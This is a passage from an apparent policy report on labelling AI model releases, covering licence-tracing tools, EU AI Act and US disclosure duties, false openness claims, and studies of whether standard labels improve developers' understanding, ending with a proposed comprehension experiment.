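ScanCode and FOSSology identify licence texts in files, and Black Duck traces the licences of software packages. According to the July study, no tool follows a licence from a Hugging Face dataset through a model to a GitHub application. The team's prototype, LicenseRec, compares the declared licences of two linked items and suggests compatible ones. It found a workable licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. Changing the label can't resolve a conflict such as a non-commercial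 dataset behind a commercial product, so the developer has to choose another model. SPDX and CycloneDX can both record the whole chain if someone fills in the record.

### What a hosting site could refuse

Hugging Face already rejects uploads whose licence label isn't on its list of accepted licences. In the Llama 3.1 thread, a user's upload failed because the list didn't yet include "llama3.1", although that was a real licence. The list did include "unknown", so the user could have passed the check by entering that instead.

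Under Python's *PEP 639*, a package has one field for the licence identifier and another for the licence file. PyPI, the main site for sharing Python packages, checks that the listed file is in the upload. It rejected version 22.0.0 of the pyarrow package because the file was missing, according to *Expressing project vs. distribution licenses post-PEP 639*. The developer who reported this understood the purpose of the check but was frustrated to get the error at the end of a long release process. A site that adds such a check should let publishers run it in advance.

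A model site could reasonably refuse an upload in these cases:

- The tag names a standard licence, but the repository doesn't contain its text. The site could offer to add the text and ask for the copyright holder's name.
- The tag is "other", and there is no licence name or working link.
- The tag omits a version that changes the terms, as "gpl" and "cc" do.
- The licence file is clearly a different licence from the one in the tag.

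Software can check all of these facts in seconds. A licence conflict with a base model or dataset should trigger a warning, as the July study proposes, because whether a conflict exists depends on unsettled law and on which compatibility rules the site adopts. Refusing the upload could also discourage disclosure. Only 7.1% of models declare their training data, and if declaring a dataset could block an upload, the easiest fix would be to delete the declaration.

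## What laws and buyers already require to be disclosed

Governments can fine a vendor that leaves out basic facts about a model, while a hosting site can refuse the upload. The European Union's AI Act has provisions relating to all five fields of a release label, but vendors have to publish only a small part of that information and can give the rest to regulators or business customers in confidence. American rules cover fewer fields.

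### Which models and companies the AI Act covers

The relevant duties apply to general-purpose AI models. As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a billion-parameter model on a large body of text takes about that many calculations. A model that can do only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, doesn't count, however much computing went into it.

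Even the largest Olmicro model probably falls outside the rules by this test. Ai2 estimates about a week of training on 128 chips. To reach 10²³ calculations in that time, each chip would have had to average 1.3 quadrillion per second, which is more than such chips usually achieve.

The duties fall on the "provider", which is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, whether free or paid. A site that only hosts the files isn't the provider. The provider can therefore differ from the vendor on a label. For example, if Humain offered humain-m3 in the EU under its own name, Humain would be the provider, although the label lists MiniMax as the developer.

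Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the text of Article 53 as it has stood since 27 July 2026. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and national authorities;
- give information to "downstream providers", the firms that build the model into their own AI systems;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

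A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

### Dates and penalties

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but this later deadline doesn't apply to any of the example releases, which all date from 2026.

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

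The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to a model, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Fines are unlikely to come first, because the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes talks with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice".

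### When a modifier becomes the provider

Someone who fine-tunes another company's model usually takes on none of these duties. The European Commission treats a modifier as the provider of the new model if the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for the most powerful models and a third of 10²³ for the rest.

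Cursor's Composer 2 is well above the threshold. Cursor has said that Kimi K2.5 accounts for a quarter of the final model's computing. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing as Moonshot AI had, which is nine times the threshold. The ratio might change if Cursor and the Commission counted computing differently, but probably not by a factor of nine.

Cursor's duties as a provider would cover only its own modification. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says such a modifier should clearly name the original model in its public summary of training content. A summary for Composer 2 should therefore name Kimi K2.5, which Cursor's launch announcement didn't mention.

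The rule misses most derived models. A company that used 20% of the original computing for further training could sell the result under a new name without becoming its provider, and these provisions would not require it to name the base model. Compressing a model uses almost no training computing. The same is true of adding and subtracting weights, as TylorShine did to make RAI-3.0-R1-VECTOR. The threshold sensibly spares small developers paperwork, but a buyer who wants to know the base model of such a release has to rely on a voluntary label.

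### The exemption for open source models

Article 53 exempts some providers from the first two duties, documenting the model for authorities and giving information to downstream firms. These providers don't need an EU representative either. To qualify, they must release the model under a free and open source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission explains that releasing a model under an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal anything substantial about its training data.

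Qualifying as open source under this exemption saves a vendor money. The vendor doesn't have to compile the documents or keep old versions for ten years, and a foreign vendor also doesn't have to pay a representative. The exemption doesn't require the release of training code or data, so a model released with only open weights can qualify. The 20 models that RedMonk classed as Open Weights AI would presumably pass the licence test.

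The Commission's guidelines disqualify a licence if it limits use to non-commercial or research purposes, bans redistribution, requires extra licensing above a certain number of users, or requires separate commercial licences for particular uses. The licences for Kimi K3 and the 2.4T Qwen model fail the last condition because they require some businesses to get a separate agreement. Copyleft licences can pass because the Commission allows a licence to require that modified versions be shared on the same terms.

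Two kinds of licence are harder to classify:

- Kimi K2's modified MIT licence has a display condition for large products. The Commission allows conditions that ensure attribution but objects to restrictions that depend on the number of users, and this condition is arguably both.
- OpenRAIL licences, such as BLOOM's, forbid certain uses. The guidelines tolerate safety terms that are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular users. BLOOM could therefore count as open source in EU law while getting the G7's lowest label.

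A provider can also lose the exemption by charging money. The Commission counts a licence that is free for academics but not for businesses, compulsory paid support, and a model that people can use only on the provider's own paid or advertising-funded site as charging. Optional paid extras don't count, so Alibaba can sell access to Qwen3.8-Max without affecting the exemption for its free 27B model. Collecting personal data in exchange for access does count, unless the provider uses the data strictly for security. A provider that releases a model under an open licence could therefore lose the exemption by requiring people to give their name and employer before downloading it.

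Models with "systemic risk" can't be exempt, whatever their licence. The law presumes this risk above 10²⁵ training calculations. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. By that rule, Kimi K3 would reach the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, and Qwen3.8-27B after about 62 trillion, ten times the size of the dataset behind Olmo 3. Later stages of training add to the total, but the 27B model is probably well below the threshold.

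| Release | Exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | Weights not public |
| Kimi K3 | No | Some businesses need a separate agreement |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Probably | Apache 2.0, free weights, probably below 10²⁵ |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | No | Some businesses need a separate agreement |
| Olmicro | Probably doesn't need to be | Probably below 10²³ |

All of this depends on the Commission's reading of the law. The guidelines aren't binding on providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "free and open-source licence" means in the Act.

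### The Model Documentation Form

Providers that aren't exempt can show that they meet the documentation duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing it is voluntary. It comes with the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, in which each item is marked for the AI Office, national authorities, downstream firms, or some combination of them. These items correspond to the fields of a release label:

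| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, model name and base models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proof of authenticity, such as a hash | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of parameters | Exact | Range | Range |
| Ways of getting the model | With level of access | With level of access | List of ways |
| Licence | Link or copy | Link or copy | Type |
| Training data, code and other extras on offer | Yes | No | Yes |

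The AI Office and national authorities see the parts of the form meant for them only after the AI Office requests them and gives its legal basis. Downstream firms get their parts without asking, and if they need more information to use the model properly, the provider normally has 14 days to answer their request. Providers don't have to publish the form, but the Code encourages signatories to consider disclosing some of it.

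The base model entry would have helped in several of the cases where a vendor didn't name the base model. But it covers only general-purpose models "previously placed on the market", and the provider otherwise writes "N/A". A reader can't tell whether "N/A" means there was no base model or there was one that the provider thinks falls outside the definition.

The size entry is less precise than a release label. Its highest range, "more than 1T", covers both Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3, although K3 is nearly three times larger. There is no entry for active parameters. The law itself seems to require more precision, since the European Commission's *Annex XII* includes the "number of parameters" in the information for downstream firms. Article 53 protects trade secrets, which probably explains why the entry uses ranges.

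A business that builds on Claude Fable 5.2 may therefore know roughly how large the model is, but it has to keep the form's contents confidential, so "not disclosed by Anthropic" would still be the right entry on a public label.

### What the public can read

The training summary is the only document that every provider must publish, including providers exempt from other disclosure rules. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for general-purpose AI models* (2025) begins with the provider's name and contact details, the exact versions of the model, the date of the last update and links to earlier versions of the summary. Providers should update the summary every six months if they keep training the model on new data, or sooner if the change is significant. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for general-purpose AI models*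 (2026), which covers its model Apertus, is version 1.5, dated 17 July 2026.

This summary is useful for filling in the vendor and source availability fields, but it isn't the same as the "data information" that the Open Source Initiative asks for. The Act requires only a "sufficiently detailed summary" on the Commission's template, which could contain much less. An entry such as "EU training summary, version 1.5, July 2026; training data not released" avoids confusing the two.

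### American rules

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. When a developer releases such a model, it must publish a report that gives the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The report supplies the vendor and part of the licence field for a release label. The report needn't state the number of parameters, the base model or whether anyone can download the weights.

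Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post a summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material.

In December 2025 the White House budget office, in memorandum M-26-04, told federal agencies to obtain an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card from companies that sell them language models. The memorandum didn't prescribe a format for the card, so a vendor could supply one that omits the parameter count and the base model. An agency that wants those facts has to require them in its own contract. The origin of the weights could also become a condition of sale if Washington restricts Chinese models, but in OpenUK's account of the July 2026 proposals, rumours of an executive order gave way to talk of "soft power".

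| Rule | Vendor | Size | Weight access | Source availability | Licence | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation form | Provider, base models | Exact or range | Ways of getting the model | Extras on offer | Link or type | Authorities, downstream firms |
| EU training summary | Provider, modified model | – | – | Summary of training content | – | Everyone |
| EU open source exemption | – | – | Weights must be public | No code or data needed | Must be free and open source | Everyone |
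| SB 53 report | Website, contact | – | – | – | Restrictions on use | Everyone |
| AB 2013 | – | – | – | Summary of datasets | – | Everyone |
| M-26-04 | Depends on the card | Depends on the card | Depends on the card | Depends on the card | Use policy | Federal buyer |

Only the EU exemption rewards a vendor for calling a model open source. The G7's non-binding labels carry no such reward.

### Whether a false claim of openness is illegal

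In the EU, the most direct risk comes from wrongly claiming the open-source exemption. A provider that misclassifies its licence as open source and prepares no documentation has broken Article 53 and could be fined. Downstream firms are the most likely to notice the missing documents, and they have a right to complain to the AI Office. A vendor that advertises a model as open source but still fills in the form wouldn't face this risk.

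Ordinary advertising law could cover a vendor's misleading claims about a model. EU rules ban misleading claims to consumers and, separately, misleading advertising aimed at businesses. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, and competitors can sue over false advertising.

In *Neo4j v. PureThink*, the defendants took a competing database company's software licence, removed a clause that barred selling the software, and promoted the result as free and open source. A federal court in California held that this was false advertising because they had no right to remove the clause. An appeals court upheld the order against them in 2022.

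A similar case about a model would be harder to win. The Neo4j court could compare the claim with a licence, and the meaning of "open source" for software is fairly settled. A model vendor accused of misusing the term could point out that experts disagree about what it requires for training data. The plaintiff would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers, many of whom only want weights they can use commercially.

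Specific claims leave less room for that defence. If a vendor advertises "Apache 2.0" but the licence file contains a revenue threshold, or advertises "training code included" but the folder is empty, the files contradict the claim. The fields of a release label are therefore easier to enforce than the word "open", but this gives cautious legal departments a reason to prefer the vaguer word where no law requires the details.

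## Whether standard labels reduce confusion

Laws can push vendors to make labels accurate, but accurate labels help only if people understand them and act on them. The case for release labels depends on three claims: people misread the current terms, a standard label would help them understand a release correctly, and people who understand it correctly choose differently. There is good evidence that people disagree about what "open" means, indirect evidence that standard labels improve understanding, and hardly any evidence that release labels would change what people choose.

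### What people take "open source AI" to mean

The most direct evidence comes from *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), a study of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run AI models on their own computers. They used software to sort 52,518 posts by topic, then analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments in detail. The discussions date from March 2023 to January 2025.

Members disagreed about what "open source" requires of a model. Some wanted the weights, the training code and the data, because nobody can rebuild the model without all of them. Others argued that open source software has never had to include everything it uses, such as icons, since users can supply their own. They saw weights the same way, so they would call a system open source even if its developer published only the code for running it. The most relaxed members, whom Lee and colleagues call pragmatists,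 valued any release they could use. They saw little point in publishing training material that hardly anyone could afford to use, and thought the commercial limits in licences were too high to affect a typical business.

Someone who read "open source AI" on that forum could therefore expect anything from complete training data to no weights. But people can disagree about a label without misreading it. The members who argued about Llama seemed to know what Meta had released, and nobody tested whether they knew what its licence allowed. Lee and colleagues don't estimate how many members held each view. People who debate definitions on a specialist forum also probably know more than most buyers.

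Specialists use the terms inconsistently too. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) defines open-weight models as those without any restrictions, while *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* counts Llama and Gemma as open-weight despite their use policies. Toscano, who studied models with "open" in their descriptions, told an OSI audience that if he asked everyone in the room to define "open AI", they would probably give a dozen different answers.

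Labels may also affect trust. Stack Overflow's *Open-source AI* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 developers and technologists. For personal or school projects, 66% trusted open-source AI and 52% trusted proprietary AI. For development work, the figures were 61% and 47%. However, 44% considered open-source AI a security risk. Because 82% of respondents had experience with open source technology, many may have favoured it already. Stack Overflow also counted Llama as open source, which the Open Source Initiative doesn't. The results don't show whether respondents trusted the label or particular models they had tried.

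McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI* has the same problem. More than half of its respondents reported using an open source solution for AI models, but the most common open source AI tools in its findings included Llama and Gemma. The share would probably be much lower under the Open Source Initiative's definition.

To isolate the effect of the words, researchers could randomly assign people to see the same model described as either "open source" or "open weights", then ask both groups what they think the label allows them to do with it and how much they trust it. No published study seems to have done this.

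### How well developers read licences

Almeida, Murphy and colleagues (2017), in *Do Software Developers Understand Open Source Licenses?*, came closer to measuring misreading. They described situations involving three software licences and asked 375 people, mostly experienced developers, what each licence allowed. After dropping one unclear scenario, they compared the answers in 42 cases with those of a lawyer who specialised in open source.

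Developers did well when a case involved a single licence. In the simplest case, someone uses a software library in an app that only they will run, and more than 94% of developers gave the lawyer's answer for each licence. Developers did worse when a case combined licences. When the library was under the GPL and the person wanted to release the app under the Mozilla Public License, only 63% agreed with the lawyer about whether this was allowed, and 15% were unsure.

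Respondents matched the lawyer in 26 of the 42 cases, or 62%. Almeida and colleagues counted a case as a match when at least 70% of respondents gave the lawyer's answer, so a case where two thirds did so didn't count. The 62% is therefore not the average developer's score.

The survey probably overstates how well developers in general understand licences, since 85% of respondents had chosen one for a project before. Developers had the most trouble with cases involving more than one licence, and AI products routinely combine a base model, fine-tuning data and an application under separate terms. A label with one clear licence field would help least in these cases, unless it also showed the base model's licence. Almeida and colleagues didn't test custom licences with revenue thresholds, which are longer and less familiar than the ones in the survey.

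### Tests of standard notices

The best evidence that a standard format helps comes from website privacy policies. In *Privacy Papers for Policy Makers* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2010), Kelley and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University describe a "nutrition label" for these policies, a table with the same rows, columns and symbols for every company. They developed the label with focus groups and a laboratory study.

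They then ran an online experiment with 764 people, each randomly shown one of five formats. Three were standard formats: the full table, a shorter table and a short text with fixed wording. The other two were a complete policy and a "layered" notice, which is a summary that leads to the full policy, both used on real websites. Participants answered 15 scored questions, some of which required them to compare two companies.

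People with the standard formats were significantly more accurate than those with the full policy, and 26 to 32% faster. They were also 22% faster than people with the layered notice. The short text did well, as the tables did, so Kelley and colleagues credit the standardisation as a whole, not the table. For a release label, this suggests fixed fields and wording matter more than the layout.

Part of the gain may come from the list of definitions that accompanied the standard formats. The designers of the label also ran the test themselves. They paid people to look for answers, so the experiment shows what people can find when asked to look, and many would never look otherwise. On questions about a single policy, people in all five groups felt confident that they had understood it, although their accuracy differed. A vendor that asks customers whether its label is clear could therefore get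 a reassuring answer from people who have misread it.

*A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies* reports a less encouraging result from an experiment with 749 internet users, who couldn't reliably understand companies' practices in any of the formats tested. Readers of layered notices were faster but less accurate than readers of ordinary text. One standardised format did improve accuracy on the harder questions. Easier prose made no difference to performance, which is a reason to doubt that vendors could fix the problem just by writing clearer model pages.

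Together, the two experiments suggest that a standard format can help, but a poor one may only lead people to the wrong answer sooner. Privacy policies are also harder to label than model releases in one respect, because they describe what a company does with data out of sight, while the availability of a model's weights is a simpler fact.

### What documentation has done for AI models

Researchers studying AI documentation have mainly measured how much of it exists. *What's documented in AI?*, the 2024 study of 32,000 model cards, found that developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. In a trial, the researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found a moderate association between the new cards and higher weekly downloads.

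That trial is the closest thing to an experiment on AI release documentation, but it measured popularity, not whether readers understood the documentation. A person can download a model without understanding its licence, and a fuller page may get more downloads simply because it is easier to find in a search. The result still gives vendors a commercial reason to write a card.

Since then, cards have become almost universal among popular models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 425 (85%) stated a licence, but only 106 (21%) referred to an acceptable-use policy. By comparison, RedMonk found almost 70% of models across the whole site without a licence.

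The cards' depth depended on the developer, and popularity explained less than 1% of the variation. The researchers measured depth by counting words related to safety and governance, a crude measure because a card can score well by repeating a standard warning. Even so, thorough cards evidently don't attract enough extra downloads to show up in the data.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a scorecard from researchers at Stanford and other universities, found that large developers had become less open about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall comes from the researchers adding new companies and new indicators that made the test harder. The index still shows that developers can meet a demanding standard, as IBM did, but that a public ranking doesn't make most of them try.

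### Whether better information changes choices

In a survey of more than 950 developers for Mozilla, 31% prioritised licensing terms and 26% ownership, although cost and privacy were the main reasons for choosing a model. The Reddit users in Lee and colleagues' study cared about control for practical reasons. One had seen unannounced changes to a hosted model break their workflow, and another needed a local model to protect therapy patients' privacy. These users would use the weight access field, but they already know to look for it.

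Labels on connected devices, such as cameras and smart televisions, provide better evidence. Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay*, asked people to choose between products that differed in price, functions and security label. People were more likely to choose a labelled device than an unlabelled one, unless the label implied weak security. For two of the labels, they would pay as much for security as for better functions. These purchases were hypothetical. Security labels also signal quality, whereas a release label often contains facts that are good for one buyer and irrelevant to another.

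A recent chatbot experiment shows that changing people's opinion of a system needn't change its effect on them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. Participants saw either no label, a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that warning plus a statement about the harm this can do.

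Both warnings reduced people's trust in the chatbot's morals, by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations. No banner measurably changed how strongly people believed they were in the right or whether they intended to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided beforehand that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter, and their data don't always rule out one that large. With the basic warning, for example, people's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.03.

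A release label is easier to act on than these banners because people don't have to resist flattery during a conversation. A company that learns it needs a separate agreement to sell access to Kimi K3 has an obvious next step. But if only one affordable model can do the work, the company may choose it regardless of its label. A fair test of whether labels affect choices would therefore have to offer people a real alternative.

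### Objections to labelling

Vendors fill in their own labels, so a label can be wrong, and people may trust it anyway. Apple requires app developers to provide a privacy label summarising the data they collect. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,759 iPhone apps. Of those whose labels declared no data collection, about 80% contained a tracking library. An app may contain a library without using it, but more than two thirds of these apps contacted a known tracking company's server when first opened.

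Jewitt and colleagues found that most models labelled with a permissive licence lack the licence text. People may lose trust in a labelling scheme once they notice such errors. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, found that users' trust was fragile after mislabelling. With release labels, the greater danger is that errors go unnoticed, because outsiders can rarely confirm that a vendor has named the right base model or training data.

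Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of labels for AI models, most often wanted an impartial third party to issue the labels. A third party would face the same limit, but its labels could at least distinguish entries that someone has checked from those based only on the vendor's claims.

A short label may omit the clause that matters. The lawyer Hintze argues in *In Defense of the Long Privacy Statement* that no short notice, icon or "nutrition label" has proved a satisfactory substitute for a full privacy statement. The results for the layered notices support this. Readers who could have continued to the full policy gave less accurate answers, presumably because some stopped at the summary.

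A licence field answers most of this objection if it lists the conditions that would stop some readers from using the model, at least when those conditions are clear, as with Kimi K3's revenue threshold. No label of reasonable length can settle borderline cases, such as whether a chatbot counts as selling access to a model, but a good label makes clear that they exist.

If customers or regulators reward a label, vendors will do the least that earns it. This already happens with model cards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* found that about three quarters of the 500 cards it examined included safety-related terms, but many offered only general disclaimers, such as that the model may produce harmful content, without describing any tests.

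Separate fields reduce but don't remove vendors' temptation to exaggerate, because there is no overall grade to aim for. If a government bought only models with published training code, every vendor would have a reason to exaggerate in that field. A buyer who relies on one field should therefore check that field most carefully.

Developers already have four sets of terms for openness, and a fifth could add to the confusion. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, considers how to certify AI for public use and recommends adopting the existing Model Openness Framework as the reference standard for openness. A release label can also reuse existing terms by taking its licence identifiers from SPDX and its component names from the framework.

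The field names would still be new, and each vendor could define them differently. The labels would then look comparable when they weren't, which is worse than having pages that are obviously different. This objection is strongest while vendors design their own labels, and would be much weaker if a large hosting site adopted one set of definitions.

### The missing experiment

A small experiment could test whether a release label improves understanding. Researchers would recruit developers who choose or install AI models and randomly give each developer a standard label or an ordinary model page. Both groups could open the licence and the other files, as they could at work. The researchers would keep the real terms but change the models' names so that people couldn't answer from memory.

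Each developer would then decide what somebody may or can do with a model. These questions use the facts of the example releases:

| Release behind the question | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | May a large bank run it for its own staff without a separate agreement? | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | May a cloud company earning $50 million a year sell access without asking the vendor? | No |
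| Qwen3.8-27B | Must an app with 150 million users display the model's name? | No |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Can a researcher search the training data for a benchmark question? | No |
| Olmicro | Can a university resume training from an intermediate checkpoint? | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Can a hospital run it on its own computers? | No |

Two lawyers should answer the licence questions independently, and the researchers should drop any question on which the lawyers disagree. Almeida and colleagues had only one lawyer, and they found after the survey that one of their scenarios was unclear. Someone who hasn't seen the label should write the final questions, perhaps from questions developers have posted on forums. Otherwise the questions will match the label's fields, and the test will favour the label.

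The main measure would be whether a developer answers one chosen question correctly, such as the one about the cloud company. Suppose that half of the people with an ordinary page get it right. To detect a rise to 65%, with an 80% chance of finding a real effect of that size and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number needed in each group is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 166

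The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error rates, the next term measures how much individual answers vary, and the divisor is the square of the difference to detect. A slightly more exact formula gives 170 people per group, or 340 in all. Kelley and colleagues had a similar number, about 153 per format. Detecting a smaller gain would take many more people, about 390 per group for a rise from 50% to 60%.

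About 750 people would have to start the study for 340 to finish it, if they dropped out at the same rate as in Almeida and colleagues' survey, which 375 of 825 people finished. If people with the ordinary page gave up more often, those who remained might be unusually patient and make that page look better than it is. The researchers should therefore keep the questionnaire short and report how many people left each group.

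A test of the labels should measure accuracy first and time second, because layered notices made readers faster but less accurate. An "unsure" option would distinguish people who know they need a lawyer from people who are confidently wrong. Asking people how confident they are would show whether the label makes confident errors worse.

Besides testing comprehension, the researchers could give some people a label that contradicts the licence file and count how many notice. They could also ask everyone to pick one of three models for a described business, which would show whether people who understand the terms choose differently. Each of these tests needs its own sample size, because 170 people per group is enough only for the main question.

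It would be best to run the experiment before anyone adopts a standard. When the American government brought companies and other groups together to standardise privacy notices for smartphones, a user study came only near the end and exposed problems that the negotiators had neglected. An early test would be cheap. Paying 340 developers $60 an hour for 20 minutes each would come to $6,800.
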